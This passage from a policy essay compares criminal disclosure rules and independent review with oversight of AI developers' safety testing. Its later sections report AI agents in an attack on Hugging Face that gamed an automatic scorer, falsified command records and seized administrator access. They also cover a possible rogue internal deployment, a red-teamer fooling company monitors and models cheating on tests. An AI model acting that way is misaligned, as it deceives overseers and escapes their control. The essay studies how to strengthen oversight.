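Meehan gave different explanations for the omission. In December 2006 he testified that he and Nifong had agreed to report only the matches. At Nifong's disciplinary hearing he called the omission "poor judgment on my part" and said Nifong had not directed it, according to Newsday's *DNA expert testifies he omitted evidence*. He also said the report was never meant to be complete and that Nifong had not asked for a final one (The Washington Times, 2007). The disciplinary panel concluded that Nifong had told him to report only the positive matches. Whichever account is right, the omission came to light because the defence got the data, and nobody had to prove intent first.

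Mosteller (2008), in *Exculpatory Evidence, Ethics, and the Road to the Disbarment of Mike Nifong*, gives full open-file discovery the main credit in the Nifong case. The Brady rule and the ethics rule on favourable evidence had produced nothing in that case or in two earlier North Carolina death penalty cases. The state had also opened prosecutors' files to prisoners appealing against death sentences, and courts reversed nine capital cases over the following decade.

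But the open-file law was not enough on its own. Nifong withheld the data for five months after the first report, until a judge intervened. It also helped that the defendants had lawyers with the time to study it. Nifong argued that he had disclosed the results because they were somewhere in the pages he eventually provided. Law Journal Newsletters (2007) points out that courts have long rejected this kind of defence, holding that a prosecutor can't comply just by handing over a huge volume of documents.

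### An open state and a closed one

Turner and Redlich compared North Carolina with neighbouring Virginia, where prosecutors at the time had to disclose witness statements and police reports only if they were exculpatory. The survey ran from September 2014 to January 2015, and the analysis covers 192 prosecutors and 445 defence lawyers. They reported how often prosecutors disclosed various kinds of evidence before a defendant pleaded guilty. The table gives the percentage who answered "always".

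| | Prosecutors, North Carolina | Prosecutors, Virginia | Defence, North Carolina | Defence, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 98.6 | 44.4 | 89.4 | 28.0 |
| Witness statements | 98.6 | 34.7 | 61.7 | 10.8 |
| Witnesses' criminal records | 25.7 | 42.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Exculpatory evidence the prosecutor has | 97.3 | 99.2 | 46.2 | 35.0 |
| Impeachment evidence the prosecutor has | 89.0 | 96.6 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
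| Favourable evidence another agency has | 59.7 | 83.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Both sides agreed that North Carolina's prosecutors disclosed far more police reports and witness statements. Witnesses' criminal records were an exception. North Carolina prosecutors often don't look these up until shortly before trial, and some think the defence can do it, since the open file already contains the witnesses' names.

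The answers about exculpatory evidence show how little a self-report can reveal. Nearly every prosecutor in both states claimed always to disclose it, so nobody could tell from these answers which state had open files. Their answers about witness statements make the difference between the states obvious. A witness statement is easy to identify, but a prosecutor has to judge whether something is exculpatory. Turner and Redlich suggest that prosecutors were thinking of evidence they had already recognised as exculpatory, while defence lawyers were thinking of everything they themselves would consider exculpatory.

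In North Carolina, the two sides' answers differed by 9 percentage points on police reports, 51 on exculpatory evidence and 71 on impeachment evidence. They disagreed more about items that required more judgement. AI developers would probably answer much as the prosecutors did if asked whether they always report important safety results. It would be more informative to ask them which tests they ran last month and what the score was on each.

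Defence lawyers usually can't see what a prosecutor has withheld, so their figures aren't the true rates either. Their answers are only mixed evidence for open files. A larger share in North Carolina than in Virginia said they always received exculpatory evidence, but a larger share also said they never did (10.8% against 5.2%).

Some of the best evidence for open files comes from hypothetical cases at the end of the survey. In one, an important eyewitness had failed to pick out the defendant from a set of photographs but later identified him. Almost all prosecutors in both states said they would disclose the failure. In North Carolina, 76% of defence lawyers expected the prosecutor to disclose it, compared with only 51% in Virginia. The difference was similar for an unreliable prisoner's claim that someone else had committed the crime.

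The survey has serious sampling problems. Participation was voluntary, and only 10% to 20% of the lawyers the researchers tried to reach completed it. Virginia was also debating whether to open its files at the time, so prosecutors there had a reason to present their existing practice as adequate. Michael Doucette, a Virginia prosecutor, argued that the low response rate made the study invalid. Turner and Redlich (2016) answered in *Reply to Miriam Baer and Michael Doucette's Reviews of Two Models* that other surveys of lawyers have similar rates. They added that comparing prosecutors with other prosecutors avoids the problem of what the defence can't see.

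That reply is convincing for police reports and witness statements, where the states differ too much for selection to be a likely explanation, but less so for exculpatory evidence, where the prosecutors' answers barely differ. North Carolina's open-file rule does not apply in the lower courts that handle most minor crimes, and several lawyers in the state said they received less evidence in those cases, which suggests that the law itself matters and not just a friendlier legal culture.

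### Files that nobody opens

If open files make plea deals fairer, defendants should on average get better results. In 2017 the legal scholar Ben Grunwald looked for this effect from open-file laws in North Carolina and Texas. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Braun, Wright and Turner, 2025) reports that he found no benefit to defendants in charging, plea bargaining or sentencing. He suggested that overworked defence lawyers might not be using the evidence.

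Many Texas prosecutors now upload their evidence to a website that records when a defence lawyer views or downloads it. Braun and colleagues obtained these records for 64,413 felony cases from 2018 to 2020 in four counties. They gave the counties invented names to keep the data confidential.

| County | Felony cases | Defence opened nothing | Lawyers with at least one unopened case |
|---|---|---|---|
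| Pentagon | 20,705 | 27% | 61% |
| Rectangle | 25,755 | 4% | 36% |
| Triangle | 15,236 | 19% | 61% |
| Circle | 2,717 | 5% | 40% |

Across all four counties, lawyers opened none of the evidence files in about 15% of cases. The website was almost always the only way to get the evidence, so these lawyers had probably not seen it elsewhere. The real amount of unread evidence must be higher, because a lawyer who opened one file out of 30 counted as having opened the case, and a download doesn't show that anyone read the file.

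Lawyers were more likely to open files when the charge was more serious. In Pentagon County they opened nothing in 4% of homicide cases but 32% of drug cases. The least experienced lawyers were the most likely to open files. For a typical robbery case with a single file, the researchers' model gives about an 85% chance that a lawyer would open an image and a 19% chance for a video. Lawyers were also less likely to open any particular file when the case had more files, and in Triangle County the average case grew from 21 files in 2018 to 42 in 2020.

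Turner, Wright and Braun (2023), in *Neglected Discovery*, asked more than three dozen Texas defence lawyers why this happens. The lawyers mentioned low pay, heavy caseloads, poor technical skills, the volume of material and sometimes laziness. Some clients also want to settle quickly, since a defendant in jail who can go home today by pleading guilty may not want to wait while a lawyer watches ten hours of video.

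Unread files are probably only part of the reason Grunwald found no benefit. Suppose open files bring out new favourable evidence in 5% of cases, and half of those defendants get a better result. Only 2.5% of all cases would change, or about 1.9% if lawyers ignored a quarter of the files. An effect that small is easy to miss in statewide averages, though it would matter a great deal to 19 defendants in every thousand. His result is evidence against the claim that open files transform ordinary plea bargaining, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they prevent occasional disasters.

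### Witnesses, costs and missing pages

Prosecutors' most common objection to open files is that witnesses may be intimidated or manipulated. In Virginia, 47% named this as a major disadvantage, compared with 10% in North Carolina, where prosecutors had used open files for a decade. One Virginia prosecutor described a defendant who played a recording of a drug purchase to other suspects, who recognised the informant, killed him and shot his wife in the head. Only one North Carolina prosecutor described a case of retaliation. Someone had beaten up an informant, and the prosecutor doubted that disclosing the file later would have prevented it.

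Fox (2013) makes a different objection, that a defendant who has seen the prosecution's case can tailor a defence to fit it. Some defence lawyers admitted that clients do this. Defendants can also do it after hearing the evidence at trial, but most cases never reach trial.

Open files also take work. Staff have to copy documents, remove private details and record what they sent. North Carolina spent about $4.2 million on an electronic system for this between 2006 and 2011. Prosecutors in both states still named efficiency as the main advantage of open files, since they spent less time deciding what to disclose and arguing about it. Of the 64 North Carolina prosecutors who said whether the system worked well, 58 said it did. Earlier, though, around the time of the Duke case, the libertarian magazine Reason reported that the North Carolina prosecutors' association had secretly drafted a bill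 to undo much of the 2004 law.

The hardest problem is that an open file contains only what someone puts in it. About a quarter of North Carolina's defence lawyers complained of incomplete files, usually because the police had not passed everything on. Some lawyers thought open files made this worse, since a prosecutor who has handed over the whole file may feel no need to ask the police for more. A Virginia prosecutor predicted that officers would respond to a mandatory rule by writing less down. The survey can't show whether they do, but Meehan's report shows how writing less down could keep evidence out of a file. He told Nifong the damaging results in person, and the underlying data were the only written record of them.

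New York tried to make prosecutors collect the missing pages. Its 2020 law required them to hand over a long list of material automatically, and to certify that they had done so before telling the court they were ready for trial. If a judge later rejected the certificate, the deadline for bringing the case to trial might already have passed, and the case would be dismissed. Dismissals rose sharply, especially for minor crimes in New York City. Prosecutors complained of losing cases over trivial documents, while defence lawyers blamed the police and prosecutors for gathering evidence too slowly.

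In 2025 New York kept automatic disclosure but softened the consequences of failing to disclose. Judges now look at the prosecution's efforts as a whole when something is missing, and the defence has a deadline for objecting. These changes bring the state closer to Justice Marshall's idea of separating the duty to disclose from the consequences of a failure.

### A register of every test

An AI developer's model report resembles Meehan's ten pages because a reader can't tell what the developer left out, even if every number in it is true. The equivalent of an open file would be a register of every safety test the developer runs, with access to the raw transcripts and logs behind each one. Transcripts record what the testers asked and what the model answered, and logs record what the model did, such as the commands it ran.

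Before each test, the developer would create an entry listing the model version, the test, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and the score that would cause concern. It would add the result afterwards. Nobody could delete an entry, and if a test stopped early, its entry would stay, with the reason it stopped.

Take the earlier example of a company that has promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% on a biology test. The company's launch summary gives a score of 35%. Its register might look like this:

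| Date | Safeguards | Attempts per task | Result | In the launch summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Off | 10 | 68% | No |
| 5 March | Off | 1 | 52% | No |
| 9 March | On | 10 | Stopped: software fault | No |
| 12 March | On | 10 | 35% | Yes |

A reader would immediately see that the model is dangerous without its safeguards and that giving it one attempt instead of ten made it look safer. The reader would also want the logs for 9 March to check whether the software really failed or the company stopped a test that was going badly.

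The register would have shown how many versions of a model Meta tried before publishing the best score. It would also have shown whether OpenAI assigned the missing risk tiers, if developers had to record such assessments on it. Uncertainty about whether a test took place protects developers that stay silent, and the register would remove most of that uncertainty.

The list would not reveal a test that nobody ran, although a gap in it might prompt questions. Developers might also respond as the Virginia prosecutor expected the police to, by trying out risky ideas informally and registering only the tests they expect to go well. The rule would therefore have to cover any organised attempt to measure a dangerous ability or misbehaviour, including a quick trial run. Misbehaviour during ordinary work, such as the posts on the German wiki, would need separate reporting because it happens outside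 any test.

AI has one advantage over police work, because tests run on computers that automatically record their use. The testing software could add each test to the register, and an inspector could compare the register with the computer records. If a developer left 5% of its tests off the register, an inspector who picked 60 tests at random from the computer records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

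Some of this material should not be public, such as transcripts about how to make pathogens, or test questions that could end up in later models' training data. A list of tests might also tell competitors what a company is about to release. The regulator could see the full register from the start, and the public could see the list and a general description of the results once the model is out. Qualified readers could study the most dangerous transcripts in a secure room without taking copies. Texas has a similar rule for sexually explicit images of children, which defence lawyers must view in a secure setting instead of downloading.

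The developer should not have the final say on what to withhold. In an open-file state, a prosecutor who wants to protect a witness may have to persuade a judge, and a developer could likewise be required to persuade the regulator. To make later changes detectable, the developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each entry when it is made. This short code, calculated from the text, doesn't reveal the contents, but even a small edit would produce a different code.

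Bannon, a lawyer on the Duke defence team, had a strong reason to learn about DNA because his client faced a long prison sentence. No one has a similar reason to study a developer's logs, and there would be far more to read. The Duke team read about 18 to 31 pages an hour. At that pace, one person would need between 16 and 27 years of full-time work to read a million pages of transcripts.

Readers would have to use software, including other AI models, to search for suspicious passages, and then check those passages themselves. Reading a random sample would not be enough. If a model deceived its testers in one transcript out of every thousand, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have a 37% chance of missing every case.

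The readers would need to understand both the models and the subject of the test, and few people know enough about both AI and dangerous biology. A regulator could employ them directly or pay outside specialists, with a budget that grows with the amount of testing. The Texas lawyers' experience shows the risk of giving readers more files without more pay. The system holding the logs should also record which ones the readers open, as the Texas website does, so that the regulator can check whether anyone is looking at them.

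## Does independent review work?

Independent reviewers have found evidence officials had declared lost, statements prosecutors had hidden, and AI misbehaviour that earlier public accounts had missed. They did best when they could search the original records and publish their conclusions. But nobody knows how much review reduces withholding overall. The evidence on this from criminal justice is mostly case counts, and AI reviewers usually need the developer's permission to get access.

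Reviewers differ mainly in who appoints them, what they may see and whether they can publish. American criminal justice has tried several combinations:

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it can see | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction integrity unit | Head prosecutor | The office's own files | Head prosecutor, who decides whether to act |
| North Carolina's innocence commission | Senior state judges | Files, witnesses and physical evidence, if necessary by compulsion | A panel of judges, in strong cases |
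| Judge reading a file in private | Already in charge of the case | The disputed file | The defence, if the judge finds something material |
| Investigator in the Ted Stevens case | Trial judge | Prosecutors' notes, emails and testimony | The public |

### Prosecutors checking their own convictions

A conviction integrity unit is a team inside a prosecutor's office that re-examines the office's old cases. By the early 2020s, about a hundred of the more than 2,000 local prosecutors' offices in America had one. These units can read the prosecution file without going to court, so they can find a witness statement that the defence never knew existed.

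The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* lists 147 exonerations for that year, at least 104 of which involved official misconduct. Conviction integrity units helped secure 62 of the 147, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* (2025). Innocence organisations, which represent prisoners, took part in 53, including 22 on which they worked with the units.

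These numbers don't measure how many exonerations the units caused. The answer could be anywhere from none, if innocence organisations and private lawyers would have won all 62 cases anyway, to 62, if everyone would have stayed convicted without a unit. The registry says it can't know how many exonerations would have happened without help from units and innocence organisations, but it thinks their spread explains at least part of the rise in exonerations over the past 10 to 15 years.

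Most of the successes also come from a few large counties, and many units have no recorded exonerations. A single scandal can produce a large number. In Harris County, which includes Houston, the unit helped clear more than 100 people who had pleaded guilty to drug offences before a laboratory tested the supposed drugs and found nothing illegal. That work was valuable, but it is weak evidence of how well a typical unit would detect a hidden witness statement in a robbery case.

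A unit's independence lasts only as long as the head prosecutor wants it to. Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, which all had active units, elected new head prosecutors in 2024, and the registry did not know whether the exonerations would continue. A unit may also have to investigate colleagues in the same office. The counterpart of such a unit in an AI company would be an internal audit team that reports to the chief executive.

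### An innocence commission with power to search

North Carolina went further and created a state agency to investigate prisoners' claims of innocence. Its staff work for neither the prosecution nor the defence. They can interview witnesses, obtain documents and search for evidence, and they send the strongest cases to the agency's commissioners, who include a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a sheriff. If the commissioners think there is enough evidence of innocence, three judges hear the case.

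According to the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the commission has received 4,296 claims since it began operating in 2007, and its investigations have led to 16 exonerations, about one for every 270 claims. The commission can consider only new evidence, and it rejects more than 60% of claims for reasons such as the jury having already heard the evidence. The low exoneration rate therefore doesn't mean that it overlooks innocent people, or that nearly all the other claimants are guilty.

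In 30 cases the commission found files or physical evidence that other agencies had concluded were lost or destroyed. In some of those cases a court had ordered the earlier search and formally accepted its result. Four-fifths of the commission's exonerations came in cases where someone had said the evidence was gone.

This is still a count of cases, but it supports a stronger conclusion than a count of exonerations because we know what the holders of the evidence had reported and that a second search proved them wrong. It does not show that anyone lied, since a clerk who finds nothing on the usual shelf may honestly report that a box of evidence no longer exists. The commission has also paid for DNA tests that supported the conviction in 16 cases, so its investigators do not simply look for reasons to free people.

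The commission can't exonerate anyone by itself. In 2020 it referred the cases of four men to a three-judge panel, which refused to clear them. In 2025 another court threw out their convictions, relying partly on the commission's investigation, and the state's appeals court is now reviewing that decision.

The commission is also vulnerable to the legislature that funds it. In 2025 it asked for money for a new case database and learned that the state Senate had instead voted to abolish the commission. The commission survived, and spent part of the year explaining its work to legislators and prosecutors.

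### Judges reading files in private

When prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about a confidential file, a judge can read it alone and decide what the defence should see. Lawyers call this "in camera" review. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed it in *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), in which a man accused of sexually abusing his daughter wanted the records of a child protection agency. The Court held that the trial judge must check the file for material evidence, but that the defendant's lawyer had no right to search it.

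Having a judge review the file protects children and informants from unnecessary exposure and takes the decision away from the person trying to win the case. But a judge usually doesn't know the defence's plans, and may not notice that a date in the file contradicts an alibi witness the prosecution will call next week. In *Dennis v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court observed that judging what is useful to the defence "can properly and effectively be made only by an advocate".

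Time is another problem. The Duke lacrosse defence team needed 60 to 100 hours to work out what a DNA report had omitted, and few judges could spend that long on one disputed file. The defence must also know enough to ask for the review. Nobody seems to keep a national count of how often judges find or miss evidence that should have been disclosed.

### The Ted Stevens case

In October 2008 a jury convicted Ted Stevens, a U.S. senator from Alaska, of failing to declare gifts, mainly renovations to his house. He narrowly lost his seat days later. The main witness was Bill Allen, whose oil services company, VECO, had done much of the work. Stevens had sent Allen a note asking for a bill, but Allen testified that a friend of Stevens had told him to ignore it because the senator was only protecting himself.

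Allen had told prosecutors in an interview months earlier that he did not remember any such conversation. No agent wrote the usual formal report of the interview, and the prosecutors did not tell the defence about it. After an FBI agent complained about how the case had been handled, a new team of prosecutors found their colleagues' notes of the interview. The Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the case.

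Judge Emmet Sullivan threw out Senator Ted Stevens's conviction in April 2009. He appointed Henry Schuelke, a Washington lawyer, to investigate the prosecutors rather than leaving the inquiry to the Justice Department. Schuelke and a colleague studied more than 100,000 pages of documents and questioned the prosecutors under oath. In 2012 the judge published their report of about 500 pages, over the objections of some of the lawyers it named. Schuelke concluded that the case had been "permeated by the systematic concealment of significant exculpatory evidence". Among other things, prosecutors had not disclosed that the foreman of the renovation of Stevens's home understood that the bills sent to Stevens would include VECO's work.

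The Justice Department's own ethics office investigated the same events and found that two of the prosecutors had acted recklessly, whereas Schuelke found that they had intentionally concealed evidence. Both were suspended, but an appeals board later overturned the suspensions. We can't be certain whether Schuelke or the ethics office was right about their motives. But without the outside investigation, the public would have had only the department's more lenient account.

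The Schuelke report is strong evidence that an investigator with compulsory powers can explain how concealment happened, but weaker evidence that one can discover it, because the new prosecutors had already found the most important notes. Such investigations are also extremely rare, and most defendants lack the prominence and expensive lawyers of the senator in this case.

### Letting a reviewer into an AI company

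In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit testing organisation, carried out the most ambitious outside review of AI developers so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking.

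Few developers would have volunteered this about themselves. METR argues that examining a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than examining one model at launch, because much of the risk arises during internal use.

But the companies kept some control over what the public learned. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says METR prepared a private report for each company and a single public report on all of them. A company could also withdraw without the public learning that it had joined and then left.

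METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it can offend a developer without losing income, but it can't easily do without the access developers provide. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the three it produced independently all concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

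### What silent withdrawal does to a sample

Suppose ten companies join a review, and four of them have monitoring software that an AI agent could easily switch off. The companies see the findings before publication, and three of the four with the flaw withdraw.

| | Companies in the public report | Companies with the flaw | What a reader can work out about all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40% have the flaw |
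| Three leave and the reviewer says so | 7 | 1 (14%) | Between 10% and 40% have it |
| Three leave silently | 7 | 1 (14%) | Nothing, because the reader doesn't know there were ten |

Every sentence in the third report could be true, and the flaw would still look about a third as common as it is. If the reviewer announces the three departures, readers can tell how wrong the 14% figure might be. They may also assume the worst about the companies that left, which gives companies a reason to stay. Companies that can withdraw silently don't have that reason, because nobody knows to suspect them. An AI developer can avoid suspicion in the same way if nobody knows it ran a test.

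There is no public evidence that any company used this right in METR's pilot, and the four that remained include the best-known American developers. The right could matter even if nobody used it, because a reviewer who might lose a quarter of the sample has a reason to soften criticism. But companies might have refused to join without an exit, and there would have been no report. A sensible compromise for later reviews would be to name the participants at the start and let any of them leave publicly.

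### How dependence on access can shape findings

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team lasting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. METR publishes the results, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

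METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of such a review, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The reviewers could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that it had made redactions for Anthropic and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

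That is much better than an undisclosed deletion, because readers know where to be careful, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader would be most useful in those cases.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is close to worthless because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

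Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture helps customers adopt AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

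The best evidence on whether independent review works comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

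Unlike the factory auditors in Gujarat, METR isn't competing for business, so its reports are unlikely to be nearly as wrong as theirs were. It has published plenty that its hosts probably disliked. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that a reviewer's expertise offers little protection if the company under review can replace that reviewer with a friendlier one.

### Government and European evaluators

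Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but the main ones still need its cooperation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press. Tokenfeed, a small news site, reports that the center has carried out 40 reviews since 2024. That figure has the same weakness as a count of exonerations, because we can't tell from it what the reviewers found or what any developer changed as a result.

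Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access to unreleased models. It publishes more of its work, including findings that reflect badly on the whole industry. In one recent study of hacking ability, every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

The EU has both weak and strong reviewers. A developer that follows the Code of Practice must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model that poses systemic risks. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and it doesn't need any if it searched early enough and found nobody suitable, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The results go into the developer's confidential report to the AI Office.

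The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and requires the developer to provide access. On paper, this reviewer has everything METR lacks except the right to stay inside the company permanently. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record to judge. The Commission also draws on a small pool of experts. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office and is a partner of the British institute.

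### Proposals for compulsory review

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside review a legal duty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them. Several would fill gaps in the present state laws:

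- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
- The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
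- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

The remaining principles are about the speed of AI development. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's earlier proposals were milder. Its June framework, described in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

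The difference over licences matters because, if anyone may call themselves an evaluator, a developer can look for a lenient one, as the Gujarat factories could. An evaluator whose licence the government can withdraw has to worry about the government as well as the developer. But licensing doesn't solve the whole problem unless the government also assigns evaluators to companies.

Members of Congress have proposed other versions. After the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties drafted a bill that would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models itself. Developers that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, Biometric Update reports, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

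### Too weak, or too convenient?

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Others doubt that the necessary reviewers exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar proposal from OpenAI and finds that it describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. A law could therefore end state rules before there are reviewers to do the work.

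The opposite complaint is that the plans are regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to favor themselves and hold back competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Some investors make the same charge and worry that the plans would hurt developers who release their models openly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. The leading company loses less than its rivals if they all have to slow down.

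Whether the proposal is good doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Outside testing would cost small companies proportionately more, but a revenue threshold such as California's $500 million would exempt them. The capture argument is more persuasive against letting developers choose their evaluators, write the standards and redact the results. Both groups of critics want nearly the same change there, though they probably agree on little else.

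It may be a while before either group gets its way. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised a bill, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything that passed.

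### When review has found what self-reports missed

Reviewers have found the most when they checked things for themselves. During METR's pilot, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have raised the alarm almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's own notes and planning. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A reviewer who only read the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have found none of them. The English inspectors who open prosecutors' files and the people who search evidence rooms in North Carolina also succeed largely because they look at the material themselves.

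Independent review also works better when reviewers can read the raw records of an event that is already public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Their 91-page report changed the public account considerably, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. More agents had taken part and set up more message boards than outsiders knew, and the agents had falsified records of the commands they ran.

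The reviewers also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. People had believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, but they had already worked out how to get any answer. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it. This matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the answers would not have stopped them.

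In a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the reviewers said that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the removals they noted. But the review mostly covered 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded OpenAI's internal investigation and the agents' gaining full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after such incidents, since everyone who had examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent.

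METR's own request is more technical. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or check investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Even that might not be enough if humans can't read all the records. The Hugging Face reviewers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had lied about what the other agents did.

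## Do sanctions work?

Prosecutors are so rarely punished for withholding evidence that nobody can say how well regular punishment would work. Courts overturn some convictions, but the prosecutors responsible almost never lose their licences, pay damages or go to jail. With AI developers, the size of the penalty is also a problem. California's maximum fine is probably too small to influence a decision about a major release, even if the state caught every violation. The EU's maximum fine could be large enough, but only if regulators discovered a substantial share of the violations.

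### What can happen to a prosecutor

| Possible consequence | How often it happens |
|---|---|
| A court overturns the conviction or sentence | In 10% of Brady claims, after ten years on average |
| The bar, which licenses lawyers, disciplines the prosecutor | 44 actions in 2,012 cases of misconduct, 7 of them later dismissed |
| A judge holds the prosecutor in contempt of court | Searches of court decisions in 1972 and 1987 found no examples |
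| The state brings criminal charges | 2 indictments in 381 overturned homicide cases, neither of which reached trial |
| The defendant wins damages | Rarely possible, because prosecutors are immune and their offices nearly so |

The 10% figure comes from Garrett and colleagues, who also found that courts almost never referred the prosecutors responsible to the bar. The other figures come from *The Myth of Prosecutorial Accountability After Connick v. Thompson* (Keenan, Cooper and colleagues, 2011). The 2,012 cases are appeals from 1970 to 2003 in which misconduct of any kind led a court to dismiss the case, reverse the conviction or shorten the sentence. Prosecutors faced disciplinary action in about 2% of them.

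When a conviction is reversed, the prosecutor loses the conviction but little else. Lipscomb points out in *Fulfilling the Promise of Brady* that the usual remedies only give the defence what the law already promised. If the defence learns of withheld evidence before trial, the judge orders the state to hand it over. If it learns after a conviction, the defendant gets a new trial with the evidence included. A prosecutor who cares only about winning may as well withhold the evidence and hope the defence never finds it. The risk is even lower when a defendant pleads guilty, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose impeachment evidence before a plea deal.

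Judges can go further and forbid a retrial. An Arizona court did this for Debra Milke, who had spent 22 years on death row, because of "egregious prosecutorial misconduct". *Disclosing Prosecutorial Misconduct* (Kreag, 2019) describes how the prosecutor's office asked the court to withdraw its opinion from publication, which suggests that the publicity hurt. But judges seldom forbid retrials, since doing so can free someone who is guilty.

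### Why lawsuits and bar discipline rarely follow

In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants can't sue prosecutors for damages over Brady violations, even deliberate ones. The Court feared that lawsuits would distract prosecutors and make them timid. It added that prosecutors could still face criminal charges and disbarment. In 2009 the Court extended this immunity to supervisors who fail to set up a system for sharing impeachment evidence, although it had said in *Giglio* that large offices would need one.

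John Thompson, who spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana, sued the New Orleans prosecutors' office. The office had given its lawyers no formal training on the Brady rule. Harry Connick, who ran it, admitted that he had stopped reading legal opinions when he took office in 1974. A jury awarded Thompson $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4 in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011). It held that a single Brady violation was not enough to make the office liable for failing to train its staff, so a plaintiff normally has to prove a pattern of similar violations. The Court reasoned that the office could rely on its lawyers' professional training and on the threat of discipline.

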